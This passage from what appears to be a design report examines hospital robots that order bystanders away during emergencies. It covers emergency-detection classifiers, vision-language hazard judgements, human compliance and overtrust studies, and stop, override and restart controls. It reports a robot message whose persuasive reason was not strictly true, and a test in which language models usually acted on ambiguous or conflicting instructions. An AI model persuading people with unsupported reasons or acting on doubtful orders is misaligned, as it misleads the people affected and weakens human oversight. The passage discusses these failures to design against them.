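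A short test cannot establish that level of accuracy. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposed certification scheme for healthcare robots, would require certain robots to pause within 500 milliseconds of a patient showing distress and to detect at least 95% of standard test signals. It sets a minimum of 30 test scenarios, but notes that even a robot with no misses in 30 could have a true miss rate of about 10%. By the same reasoning, a developer would need about 75 error-free trials to show that a classifier is right 96% of the time about one group.

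### Reading patients and bystanders

*Human Emergency Detection during Autonomous Hospital Transports* (Zachariae, Widera and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that accompanies patients through a hospital as they walk or travel in a wheelchair. Software finds the patient's joints in each camera image, and a classifier uses the patient's posture to detect whether something is wrong. The recordings, described in Zachariae's *PeTRA Dataset for Human Emergency Detection*, consist of 200 videos of 20 people, with up to five people in view. If the patient falls, stumbles with a walking frame or loses consciousness in the wheelchair, the robot is meant to stop and call a nurse. If the patient stands up from the wheelchair or lags too far behind, it pauses.

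The best classifier detected 95.8% of emergency images when the patient was walking, but only 62.2% when the patient was seated. Someone unconscious in a wheelchair can look much like someone resting, whereas a fall changes the whole posture. The scores for walking patients also suggest that more than a quarter of the images flagged as emergencies were ordinary ones. About a quarter of the walking images showed emergencies, far more than on a real ward, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms in practice. A robot can reasonably stop and call a nurse in response to a flag from this classifier, because a false alarm causes only a short delay, but ordering bystanders to leave would be much harder to justify.

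Software can also try to estimate how well a bystander understands an emergency. In *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid*, Chang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this with 11 videos of students who had no medical training. Each student gave a mannequin a drone-delivered nasal spray of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Two experts rated how much the student noticed, how well they understood the situation and how well they anticipated what would happen next. The model learned to predict those ratings from the student's position and posture, and from where the people and the drone were.

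The model classified overall awareness correctly into one of three levels 63% of the time. With only two levels, high and low, it was right 71% of the time about noticing, 60% about understanding and 74% about anticipating. Guessing between two levels would be right about half the time, so the result for understanding is weak. All the test material came from the same 11 videos, and the model may do worse on a new scene.

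Low awareness is a poor reason to send someone away, even if the robot estimates it accurately. The students were the only people there to help the patient, and a confused student needed clearer instructions. The daughter in the corridor may not know what the defibrillator is doing, but she may be the only person who can interpret for her parent.

### Recognising a hazard

General AI models are also unreliable at judging from camera images whether there is any danger. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pairs of similar-looking scenes, one an emergency and the other safe. In one pair, somebody gives CPR to a person in the emergency image and to a training mannequin in the safe one. A robot could easily encounter the second scene, because hospitals hold resuscitation drills. The models recognised 70–100%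 of the emergencies but also judged 31–96% of the safe scenes to be dangerous. When four of the models were told to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more real emergencies.

Newer models still have this difficulty. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested six current models on 925 real videos of traffic and everyday life, and compared them with three people who watched some of the same clips. All six were worse than people at distinguishing the moment just before a hazard appeared from the moment just after. One second before the marked start of the hazard, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL made the opposite error, warning in only 19% of clips half a second before the accident, compared with 84% for people. A robot running Claude Opus 5.5 might order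 people to leave for no reason, while one running Nemotron might warn them too late.

The human judgements were also an imperfect standard. Any two raters agreed about 82% of the time on whether to warn, so some of a robot's apparent errors will be cases where sensible people would disagree.

Delay is a further problem. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as live safety monitors in May 2026, and the fastest typically took 3.5 seconds to respond. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, a robot would travel 4.2 metres in that time. The test included computer-generated clips of patients in danger but none of ordinary hospital scenes, so it cannot show how often the models would raise a false alarm on a ward.

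Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why such false alarms happen. Zhou gave two small models 355 pairs of images in which a construction worker stood either close to an excavator or well clear of it. The models usually rated the closer worker as in more danger, and their internal signals reflected the distance. Yet one model classified 74% of the distant workers as in danger, and the other classified all of them that way. The presence of both a worker and an excavator affected the models' scores two to three times as much as the distance between them.

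A robot with the same weakness would detect a person and a moving machine in every scene and classify the person as in danger. Zhou reduced one model's false alarms by making its decision depend on the distance it had already registered, but many remained. A hospital robot has a simpler option for the hazards it creates itself, because it can measure the distance to a person with its laser or radar, and its controller records whether an arm is moving or a lamp is on. Designers should use this data to answer the first of the five questions, and use a general AI model's judgement only as a reason to alert someone.

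### Five hard cases

**A defibrillator shock.** Letting go of the patient is a smaller step than leaving, so the second question is enough to decide this case, and the robot should say only the usual "Everyone clear". The formula for leaving would give the wrong answer because it would count the nurse as a needed person lost when she lets go, though she can be back within seconds.

**An oxygen leak.** Oxygen makes other materials catch fire more easily and burn faster. A camera cannot detect the gas, so the robot needs an oxygen sensor or a report from staff. It should raise the alert at once and keep anything that could spark away from the leak, including itself and the defibrillator. Someone is needed to close the valve, and others to move the patient. For the visitors, *B* is large, and ordering them to leave immediately is justified if they have a safe way out. If a fire starts, *C* may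 become negative even for staff, but they should decide whether they can still get the patient out.

The robot usually shouldn't order an agitated relative to leave for crying or pacing, because the simulations with actors suggested that these are weak evidence of obstruction (first question). If the relative is holding on to the patient before a shock, the robot should ask them only to let go (second question). If they are blocking treatment, the person leading the resuscitation should decide whether to give the order (fifth question).

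**A person filming.** They are probably non-essential, but lowering the phone would solve the problem. They may also be showing the scene to an emergency dispatcher or using the phone to translate. If leaving brings only a small gain in privacy (*B* = 3) and the other values stay the same, *q* must exceed 0.988 to justify an order to leave, and the classifier can't be that certain. The robot should ask the person to stop filming and tell staff if they refuse. It also has to use its own camera to detect the phone, and Weerasinghe and colleagues warn that bystanders and children caught on emergency cameras may not have consented.

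**A lone child.** A child who is giving no care and has no relative in the corridor could score 0.99 for being non-essential, so under the formula the robot would order the child to leave. The child could then get lost or walk into the path of a stretcher. Asking the third question prevents this order. The robot should instead alert an adult who can take the child somewhere safe, and until then it can ask the child to stand beside a particular member of staff. Before leading the child away, someone should find out whether the child belongs to the patient's family.

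### Claims that the formula should not outweigh

A critic could accept every number in the formula and still object to using it. The daughter's wish to stay with a parent who may be dying gives her a claim on the people treating her parent, but the formula simply weighs that wish against other people's convenience. If *B* is large enough, it will outweigh her wish. With *B* = 100, the robot needs only a 30% chance that someone is non-essential to order them out, so it could send the daughter away even after calculating that she was probably essential.

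*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between what a robot could do and what the people affected think it should do. A robot might clear a corridor efficiently but treat someone in a way that they and most of the staff would consider wrong.

One reply is to raise *C* for people with strong claims. This fails if the claim is meant to be absolute, because the threshold approaches 1 as *C* grows. The robot is never completely certain about anyone, so it could never give an order, even to an onlooker beside a fire.

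A better reply is to turn some claims into fixed limits, which the robot checks before it calculates anything:

- It never orders away someone who is giving treatment unless another person has taken over.
- It never sends off alone a child, or anyone else who cannot leave safely.
- It never orders a relative or interpreter away from the patient to make the work easier. Only a person may decide that.

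The formula then applies only to the people who remain. This protects the daughter however large *B* becomes, and still lets the robot order onlookers away from a real danger.

Fixed limits have weaknesses too. Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can list every common-sense rule a general-purpose robot would need. A list of protected people will also have gaps, so the robot should give no order when a case is unfamiliar and there is time to ask. A limit also protects the daughter only if the robot knows who she is. The simplest solution is for the robot to accept what people tell it. If she says "I'm her daughter", or says anything the robot cannot interpret, it should withdraw the order and refer the matter to staff. Some onlookers will lie to stay, but staff can correct that more easily than they can find a relative who has left.

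The hardest conflict arises when the person protected by a limit on the robot's orders is in danger. If oxygen is leaking beside the patient, the patient's daughter could die because the robot is not allowed to order her out. But the robot can still warn her, tell her which way is safe and call someone who has the authority to move her.

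## Wording the order, and how people respond

Suppose the doctor in the corridor has told the robot that the three visitors can go. The robot must now word its order so that those three people leave and nobody else does. The closest experiments involve robots that need a lift, offer advice or lead people out of a burning building, and most used videos or computer simulations. They are better evidence of why people obey machines in general than of how a relative would respond at a bedside.

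### What the message should contain

The visitors need to know that the order is for them, what to do, where to go, why, and for how long. The order should start with the first two, because people often act before a prompt has finished. Users of one defibrillator, for example, pressed the shock button early.

It is safer to identify people by where they stand or what they wear than by category. "Visitors" could include the daughter, and few people think of themselves as "non-essential persons". The instruction should also give an end point that people can see, such as "go through the blue doors", because "clear the area" leaves them to guess how far to go. Finally, it should tell people how they will get back, so that they have less reason to hover at the door and staff can find them if the patient wakes and asks for someone.

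These versions assume that a stretcher is on its way and that the doctor wants everyone except the visitors to stay:

| Person | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| The three visitors | "Non-essential persons must clear the area." | "You three by the window: go through the blue doors. A stretcher is coming. Wait there until a nurse comes for you." |
| The person filming | "Filming is prohibited. Leave immediately." | "Please put the phone down. The patient needs privacy." |
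| The wheelchair user | "You are blocking the corridor. Move." | "You can stay where you are. Someone is coming to help you." |
| The daughter, just before a shock | "Relatives must stand back." | "Let go of the patient's hand now." |
| The nurse giving compressions | "Staff who are not required should leave." | Nothing, apart from the defibrillator's usual prompts |

The message to the visitors takes about nine seconds to say at an ordinary speaking pace, but after four seconds they know enough to start walking. The message also promises a nurse, which the robot should do only if a nurse has agreed to come. The same applies to the help it offers the wheelchair user.

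### Keeping alarms for staff

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, defines three priorities. Staff must respond immediately to a high-priority alarm and promptly to a medium-priority one, while a low-priority alarm means they should be aware of something. The manufacturer sets the priority by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. In the standard's basic scheme, a high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and a rapid burst of ten sound pulses, a medium-priority alarm has a flashing yellow light and three pulses, and a low-priority alarm has a steady light.

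These signals are for the people operating the equipment. If a robot played the ten-pulse burst to get three visitors moving, the doctor would look up from the patient to find out what had failed. A robot should use alarm sounds only for dangers that staff have to deal with. The alarm should be high priority if a chest-compression device has stopped working, but low priority at most if a chair is in the robot's way, however urgent its errand. A spoken message is enough for visitors, perhaps after a soft chime that no other device on the ward uses.

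Every extra sound also adds to alarm fatigue. Staff who hear many alarms that need no action begin to respond slowly, turn the volume down or stop noticing. Tanjim and colleagues list it as something designers of hospital robots have to account for, although their experiment did not measure it. Mistaken orders would have the same effect. Once most of the onlookers had gone, even a classifier that is usually right would often flag people who were needed, and staff who had heard a few such mistakes would have good reason to ignore the next order, even a correct one. The robot should speak once, stay silent while the doctor or the defibrillator is speaking, and send anything that only staff need to know to a screen or an earpiece.

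### People whom a spoken order doesn't reach

Some people in a corridor will be deaf, will not speak the language, or will be unable to hear a robot over the shouting. *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2014) focused on visual signals because noise can drown out spoken instructions in an emergency.

Speech still has advantages for people who can hear it. In simulated resuscitations run by Tanjim and colleagues, staff whose cart spoke reported less mental demand and less effort than those whose cart blinked lights, although the overall test for mental demand narrowly missed significance (p = .054). Only 19 people in the speech group and 11 in the lights group returned the workload questionnaire. The speaking cart could not tell staff when an item was missing, which may explain some of the frustration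 they reported. One of the people who controlled the carts wanted a volume control and fuller phrases, such as "time for epinephrine" instead of just the drug's name.

A robot can speak while showing a large arrow and the same few words as text, in more than one language if the hospital's patients need it. The display has to be simple. In *Nudging or Waiting?*, Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) gave 20 people a simulated evacuation robot with a map on its front. Seven found the map helpful, but five found it hard to read, because it was too small at a distance or held too much to take in under stress.

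Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), points out that children may need a different communication style from adults, and that poor health can limit people's ability to understand a robot and to move. Changing the wording of an order cannot fix difficulty moving, so someone who does not respond may need help to move.

### Asking politely

*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of whether a robot's command works better than a polite request, as a hospital might expect in an emergency. The study showed 335 people first-person videos in which they arrived at a small lift, in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping, at the same time as a humanoid delivery robot. The lift had room for only one of them. The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and then explained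 that the food it was carrying would get cold. Participants who gave way had to wait 30 seconds.

People rated the robot that appealed as more polite, more acceptable and more trustworthy. The command produced more reactance, the annoyance and urge to resist that people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Participants had also read beforehand that the robot would either wait for humans or behave dominantly, and the videos then showed it waiting or going first. These are the shares who said they would give way:

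| What people had read, and what the robot did | Appeal | Command |
|---|---|---|
| It would wait, and it did | 68% | 50% |
| It would wait, but it went first | 62% | 56% |
| It would go first, and it did | 83% | 65% |

No difference between appeal and command was statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage for politeness, but there was no sign that commands work better. Both appeals and commands got more people to give way than saying nothing, which worked on only 34–48%.

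Expectations seemed to matter at least as much as wording. The highest figure, 83%, came from people who expected an assertive robot but met one that asked politely. A hospital could set such expectations with signs and staff briefings that explain when its robots have priority. Babel and colleagues chose a food delivery because they feared that nearly everyone would agree in an emergency, leaving no difference to measure. The gap between asking and commanding may therefore be smaller at a real cardiac arrest than it was at the lift.

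A polite order is still an order if the grammar is clear. "Please go through the blue doors" is an instruction, while "Would you like to go through the blue doors?" invites a refusal. The robot should use the question form only if people may refuse.

### Does it help to seem in charge?

Designers could also try to make the robot seem authoritative. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this without a uniform, a deep voice or threats. Its reasoning was that people might obey a robot that seemed unusually capable or seemed to be controlled by a human. In videos set in a museum, one version of the robot chatted freely, replied after irregular pauses, moved unevenly and commented on things it was not facing. The other gave short, prompt answers and moved in straight lines. The robot then made four requests: to fill in a questionnaire,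 walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen and listen to an advertisement.

The 942 participants agreed to slightly more requests from the first robot, an average of 3.53 out of four compared with 3.42 (p = .047), but reported feeling less authority in the room, 3.87 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.09 (p = .022). Both effects are tiny. The published counts for the four requests give slightly higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, with about the same gap.

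Chang, Rea and colleagues think the question about authority may have made people think of the museum rather than the robot. Alternatively, the chattier robot may just have been better company. Most participants said they had agreed because the requests were reasonable and easy, which may explain the high compliance in both groups. People most often refused to walk with the robot to its charger, the one request that involved going somewhere. About 30% of those who saw the chattier robot declined, as did about 33% of those who saw the other one. A robot that asks people to leave is also asking them to go somewhere, which is more demanding.

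An experiment at the University of Toronto found a much larger effect, with the robot less persuasive when it was in charge. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat gave 32 people difficult puzzles and memory tasks. Each person answered, heard a suggestion from a robot, and answered again. The robot ran the session alone for half of them, while Saunderson ran it for the other half and introduced the robot as a helper. The helper was about 60% persuasive for both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women.

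Each half of the experiment had 16 people, so the figures for men and women come from a handful of individuals. The experiment also changed two things at once, because only the helper robot had a human in charge. People may have trusted the helper because someone was responsible for it. The result is still useful in a hospital, where a human in charge is normally present. The robot can say "The doctor needs this space" when that is true, and anyone who doubts it can ask the doctor.

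### Why people say they comply

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they would obey a robot, rather than treating obedience as a sign of trust, as researchers often do. In the first of three studies, they interviewed 46 people who had watched videos of two robots giving instructions, one tall and semi-humanoid and the other a small box on wheels.

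| Instruction | Would obey the tall robot | Would obey the small robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow me, there is a fire | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over your identity document | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's cable | 66% | 88% |

The tall robot did better in the fire, where some people said its broad shoulders made it look like a guide or a policeman. The small one did better when the stakes seemed lower, and some people found it cute. An automated-sounding voice was persuasive in the fire because people recognized it from public announcements, but they preferred a friendly tone for the other instructions.

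In an online study, 50 participants rated different ways for the robot to back up its instruction. In the fire scenario, repeating the instruction received the most top ratings, 12 out of 50, although a promise that the assembly point was safe had a higher average rating. In their comments, participants favoured brevity, and one saw no use for statistics during an evacuation. Among another 50 people, knowing that a relevant specialist had deployed the robot raised the share who would hand over an identity document from 26% to 38%. It made almost no difference in the fire scenario, because 94% would have complied anyway.

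Many of those people had no idea where else to go and did not describe trust. One wrote that "my only option is to follow". A frightened relative in the corridor may feel just as cornered, so if the daughter walks away when the robot speaks, staff cannot infer that she agreed or thought the robot knew best. However, the studies asked people to imagine what they would do, and real smoke might change both their choices and their reasons.

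### The Georgia Tech fire experiment

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran a well-known experiment on obeying robots, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a room, but guided half of them badly. Then a fire alarm sounded, artificial smoke filled the building, and the robot directed people to an exit at the back. They could also leave by a marked emergency exit.

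All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues called this overtrust, which means following a machine further than its reliability warrants. They had expected people who saw the mistakes to stop following the robot, as participants in their earlier computer simulations had done.

They also ran smaller experiments with more serious failures. Robinette gave the overall count to R&amp;D World: of 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left through the marked exit. If those 42 include the main 26, then 11 of the other 16 also followed. In one version the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not go back the way they had come in. Only mistakes made during the emergency itself put some people off, according to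 The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

The experiment's researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. They also considered that the participants, mostly young students, may have sensed that there was no real fire, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment. Weerawardhana and colleagues add that people in an unfamiliar building may have felt that they had no choice. Each explanation is consistent with everyone following the robot, so the experiment cannot show which of them are correct.

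### When other people run the other way

Later experiments gave people something other than the robot to follow. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), recruited 480 people online and put them in a simulated office. A robot led each of them to a meeting room, either directly or by a pointless figure-of-eight route around cubicles. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. For some participants, a crowd of animated figures ran to the left while the robot signalled to the right. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

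The robot used gestures and never spoke. In half the trials it led the way to the exit. In the other half it stood still and pointed towards another robot further on, which pointed towards a third. The shares who followed the robot's directions were:

| What the robot did | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Led the way, after no mistakes | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way, after mistakes | 60% | 12% |
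| Stood and pointed, after no mistakes | 27% | 2% |
| Stood and pointed, after mistakes | 19% | 3% |

In one of the eight versions, where the leading robot had already made mistakes, about 78% of people followed the crowd. Accounts of this research often quote only that figure. When there was no crowd, a majority still followed the same unreliable robot.

The results for the pointing robots are the most relevant to an order to leave, because a robot in the corridor will usually have to stay near the patient and direct people elsewhere, as these robots did. Even with no crowd and no earlier mistakes, only about a quarter of people went where the robot pointed. Words might have helped, but the experiment didn't test them.

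### What an explanation changes

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues added messages to the hardest scenario for a robot guiding people out, in which it had made mistakes and a crowd was running the other way. They recruited 240 new participants, 60 for each message, and took the figure for a silent robot from the previous study.

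| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The robot attracted significantly more people with the message about the exit than with silence or the bare invitation. Claiming to be an emergency robot also worked better than silence, but the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. With the best message, the robot attracted almost as many people as the crowd did.

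The most effective message also shows why persuasion is dangerous. Its reason was not strictly true, because the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's, and people could not check it in 40 seconds. In a hospital, "There is an oxygen leak" would probably move people even if the sensor was faulty. Designers should therefore let the robot give only reasons that its own measurements or a member of staff can support, and should not have it choose the reason most likely to work.

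Longer explanations did not help. In a second experiment with 120 people, a 64-word message attracted 39% of people and a 14-word message attracted 42%, a difference well within chance. People who saw the long message took about 7.5 seconds longer to get out, but the published statistics for this delay are inconsistent, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### Why the results differ

In the main Georgia Tech experiment, all 13 people who had seen the robot make mistakes still followed it, compared with 12% online. The crowd in the online version accounts for much of this gap, since removing it raised the figure to 60%. A difference probably remains even after allowing for the small size of the Georgia Tech group, because the true rate there is unlikely to be much below 75%.

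Smoke, noise and a physical robot may explain the rest. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, argue that the fight-or-flight response shapes how people decide in an emergency, and that it begins only if they believe they may be in danger. Someone doing an online task doesn't believe this. But Wagner's review mentions one other experiment in which a physical robot guided people, and only about 12% of the evacuees followed it.

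The social situation also differed. A student who has just met an experimenter may feel obliged to go along with the experimenter's robot, whereas an anonymous online participant has no experimenter to be polite to. Wagner and colleagues designed their virtual-reality experiment partly to address this problem. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may use any exit and makes them lead the way out of a building, so that they know they can leave without it. Their 2022 paper describes the method but reports no results.

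The corridor resembles both experiments in some ways. The people in it are under real stress, which makes them more likely to obey the robot, but they are also watching each other. An onlooker who sees the nurse, the doctor and the daughter stay may conclude that the order isn't serious. If the visitors start to leave, the porter may follow them. The robot can therefore ask a member of staff to walk the first visitor to the doors, since the others are more likely to follow a person than a pointing robot.

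A designer can't assume that people will obey a robot's order, or that they will ignore a bad one. The second assumption is more dangerous because it relies on people's common sense to catch the robot's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the risk that people will trust robots too much as one reason for robots to keep out of people's way instead of directing them.

### When people ignore the robot

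People who stay put often have a reason. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, participants had three minutes to escape a smoke-filled school but earned money for picking up valuables on the way, which gave them a motive to disobey. Some ignored the robot to collect more items. Others doubted its route, could not make sense of its movements, or found it in their way. Thirteen of the 20 sensibly stopped following it once they could see the exit.

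Each participant tried two robots, in varying order. One kept heading for the exit and came back only if it lost sight of the person. The other stayed close and waited for a signal to go. On the first attempt, people with the robot that kept going were nearer the exit after one minute, but only two of the 20 participants got out in time with either robot. On the second attempt, 17 escaped, and the choice of robot made no clear difference. Experience of the building helped far more than the robot's strategy. Eleven people complained that the waiting robot had blocked their way as they tried to leave a room.

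The corridor robot should first check that it isn't blocking the way itself. It should then repeat the message once, with the reason in different words and an arrow on its screen, in case the person didn't hear or understand. If the person still doesn't move, the robot should stop talking to them and tell the person in charge who hasn't moved and why it matters. It shouldn't move closer, spread its arms or raise its voice. In the lift experiment, people who had not wanted to give way reported much more reactance when the robot went first anyway. A visitor arguing with a robot is also more distracting than one standing still.

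When a person refuses to leave, the robot must stop or move away if it is the source of the danger, because the person is still there and may not be able to leave. If the danger comes from something else, such as leaking oxygen, the robot should keep the warning on its screen and call for someone who can lead people out.

Some people will wait for more instructions instead of leaving or carrying on as before. Two participants at Georgia Tech waited beside the robot in this way, and during a resuscitation they would have been two extra people in the way. The message should therefore make clear that there is nothing more to wait for, and the robot should back off to its refuge once it is no longer needed. It also has to say "Don't follow me" as it goes, since people who have heard of robots that lead people to an exit may assume this one is doing the same.

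### When the wrong person obeys

When the robot speaks to visitors, a nurse giving chest compressions may stop and look round. The robot should watch for this while it is speaking and break off its sentence if it happens. The most useful thing it can then say is "Compressions have stopped", addressed to the whole team. The doctor needs only that fact to get the nurse or a porter back to work, and an apology or explanation would take longer.

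If the daughter starts to leave, the robot should instead say, "That message wasn't for you. You can stay." It should not tell her to come back, because she may be glad to go, as some relatives are. If she is already through the doors, the robot should ask a staff member to find her, explain the mistake and bring her back if she wants to come. The doctor also needs to know straight away that the team has lost its interpreter.

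A porter who leaves with the visitors is easier to miss, because nobody is watching him. After any order, the robot should compare the people who left with the people it addressed and report any difference. For example, it could say, "The porter who was going to take over compressions has left."

### When everyone leaves

A badly worded order could empty the corridor. After a loud "Clear the area", one visitor might leave, then the others, and then a bystander giving compressions who takes their leaving as confirmation of the order. If this happens before the hospital's team arrives, the patient is left alone with a machine that may be unable to help.

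The robot should cancel the order aloud, call the resuscitation team with the exact location, and say what the patient needs: "This person needs chest compressions. Can someone come back and help?" The robot has to request this help, because nobody should force a bystander to give CPR. If the people who left are still within earshot, one of them can be back within seconds.

The exception is a danger that gave everyone good reason to leave. During a fire, for example, the robot must not call people back to the patient. It should tell the fire crew and the hospital that a patient is still in the corridor, exactly where the patient is, and whether anyone stayed behind.

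Before it gives any order, the robot should confirm that someone who is staying is responsible for the patient. It should then address one small group, wait to see who moves, and speak again only if the people who should stay are still beside the patient.

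## How people interrupt and correct the robot

Overseers, the people with authority to stop, correct or take over from the robot on the spot or remotely, need a different control for each kind of mistake. For example, if the robot sends a patient's daughter away by mistake, pressing its red button will stop its wheels but won't bring her back. Cancelling the order may let her return, but the robot could order her out again half a minute later because its software still classifies her as a visitor.

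### Four interventions

| Intervention | Control | Response time | What the robot announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an order | "Cancel that", or a cancel button | Silence within half a second, a retraction within two seconds | "Ignore that message. You can stay." |
| Stopping motion | A red button on each side, and a wireless one for staff | Braking starts within 0.2 seconds | "Stopped. Staff must restart me." |
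| Taking over | A handle or joystick that moves the robot only while someone holds it | Two seconds after the person confirms | "You have control." |
| Correcting a judgement | A spoken sentence, or a tap on the person's picture on the screen | The robot repeats it back within three seconds | "She stays. She is interpreting." |

The response times are suggested targets that nobody has tested. Stopping motion needs the fastest response, because a robot moving at walking pace travels almost a metre before it stops, even if it reacts in 0.2 seconds.

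Speech is a useful way to stop the robot, especially for a nurse whose hands are on the patient's chest, but it should not be the only way. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot that can listen and talk while it works. It obeyed a spoken emergency stop in all 30 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a failure rate of about 10%. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. If a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second took that long to respond to a spoken stop, it would travel 2.7 metres before it began to brake.

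The AI model that plans the robot's actions may also fail to detect that someone has stepped in. In many designs, the model passes each movement to a separate controller and receives no new information until the movement ends. *Tripwire* (2026) tested having the model set conditions in advance that would interrupt the movement. With the strongest controller, the share of simulated episodes in which the robot touched nobody rose from 61.3% to 81.3%. Episodes with contact fell by about half, but the robot still touched someone in almost one episode in five. The red button and the laser scanner should therefore act on the brakes directly, without waiting for the model.

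When someone takes over from the robot, the main danger is a gap in which nobody has control. The robot should hold its safe state until the person confirms, and then say what they are taking over, such as "You have control. The left jaws are closed on tissue." *The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) proposes that a surgeon should always be able to intervene, override the robot or stop it. It also proposes that if the robot cannot determine what to do, for example on finding an unexpected tumour, it should tell the surgeon instead of freezing or guessing. The paper offers an ethical framework based on fictional cases and does not work out the engineering.

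A correction has to remain in force after the order that prompted it has ended. If the doctor says the daughter can stay, the robot should apply that to her wherever she stands and pass it on to any other robot that arrives. The robot may lose track of her when she goes to fetch a chair, since even good software for recognising people makes mistakes. If the robot can't tell which of two people the doctor meant, it should let both stay and ask.

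### Who may do what

| Person | Cancel an order | Stop motion | Take over | Correct a judgement | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes, for anyone supporting them | Yes | No | Yes, about who supports them | No |
| Clinician in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trained | Yes | Yes |
| Any bystander | Only an order to themselves, until staff decide | Yes | No, but may push it clear | Only about themselves, until staff decide | No |
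| Remote overseer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the clinician objects | Yes, unless the clinician disagrees | Only when someone on the spot confirms that the space is clear |
| Fire officer | Yes | Yes | Yes, to clear a route | Yes, where fire or smoke is the danger | Only to move it out |

This ranking is also a proposal. The clinician outranks the remote overseer because the overseer sees only what the robot's sensors transmit, while the doctor in the corridor has heard the daughter interpreting. The fire officer outranks everyone on where people can safely be, but not on treatment. If the officer wants the corridor cleared, the doctor still decides how to move the patient and who must go with them.

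The robot also has to know which clinician is in charge, and even the nurses in the Vancouver survey often found this hard to tell. The clinician in charge could tap a staff badge on the robot. Until someone does, the robot should accept instructions from any clinician with a badge.

### Anyone may stop it, few may restart it

It makes sense to let anyone press the red stop button but only trained people release it. A person only has to notice a danger to stop the robot safely, but whoever restarts it needs to know why it stopped, whether the danger has gone and what the robot will do next.

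Restarting a robot after an emergency stop needs care. The University of Hertfordshire's manual *Releasing the emergency stop* covers a care robot that stops if someone steps too close, if it drives too near an obstacle, if its wireless stop device disconnects or if a person presses a button. To restart it, the user clears the surroundings, releases the buttons on the robot, holds down a green button on the wireless device and turns a key, then reactivates each part of the robot from a computer. The manual warns that the robot may still have its old destination set and, if so, will immediately try to drive there.

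When the robot restarts in the corridor, a patient may be on the floor between it and its old destination. A restart should therefore erase the destination, and the robot should announce where it intends to go and wait for someone to agree. Designers have little test evidence on resuming tasks. According to *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), existing tests of robot navigation do not systematically check whether a robot can resume an unfinished task after doing another.

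The rule works poorly when stopping the machine harms the patient. Suppose a visitor sees a machine giving chest compressions, thinks it is hurting the patient and presses the red stop button. If only an authorised person can restart the machine, the patient has no blood flow until that person arrives or someone starts compressions by hand.

The compression machine should keep its stop button, because the piston could trap somebody's fingers, but restarting compressions should be easy. After a stop, the machine should release the chest, announce "Compressions have stopped", and let any member of the treating team restart it with a single press, so that a mistaken stop lasts only a few seconds. The strict restart rule can still apply to the robot's wheels and arms, which can usually stay still without harming anyone.

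People will press the stop button by accident, in a panic or to cause trouble. A false stop usually causes a delay, whereas a false restart or a false order to leave can injure someone. The robot should therefore check a person's authority before it restarts, hands over control or removes somebody's protection, but never before it stops. If one person keeps stopping the robot, staff should deal with that person. The robot should record each stop and alert staff, but should never ignore the button.

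If two people give the robot conflicting commands about its own movement, "stop" should override "go", whoever says it. If they disagree about whether people should leave, the robot should follow "stay" unless the fire officer or the clinician in charge decides otherwise. When the two people have equal rank, the robot should choose whichever action is easier to undo and tell them, "I've had two different instructions. I'm staying here."

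Designers should program these rules directly instead of leaving each conflict to a language model. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models hold back when a robot receives an instruction that is ambiguous, impossible or in conflict with the scene in front of it. The best model held back on only 39.0% of 6,069 such instructions, and a model made for planning robot actions did so on 16.5%. Newer models may do better, and the test did not cover two people contradicting each other, but the results suggest that models tend to act on doubtful instructions.

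### One overseer for twelve robots

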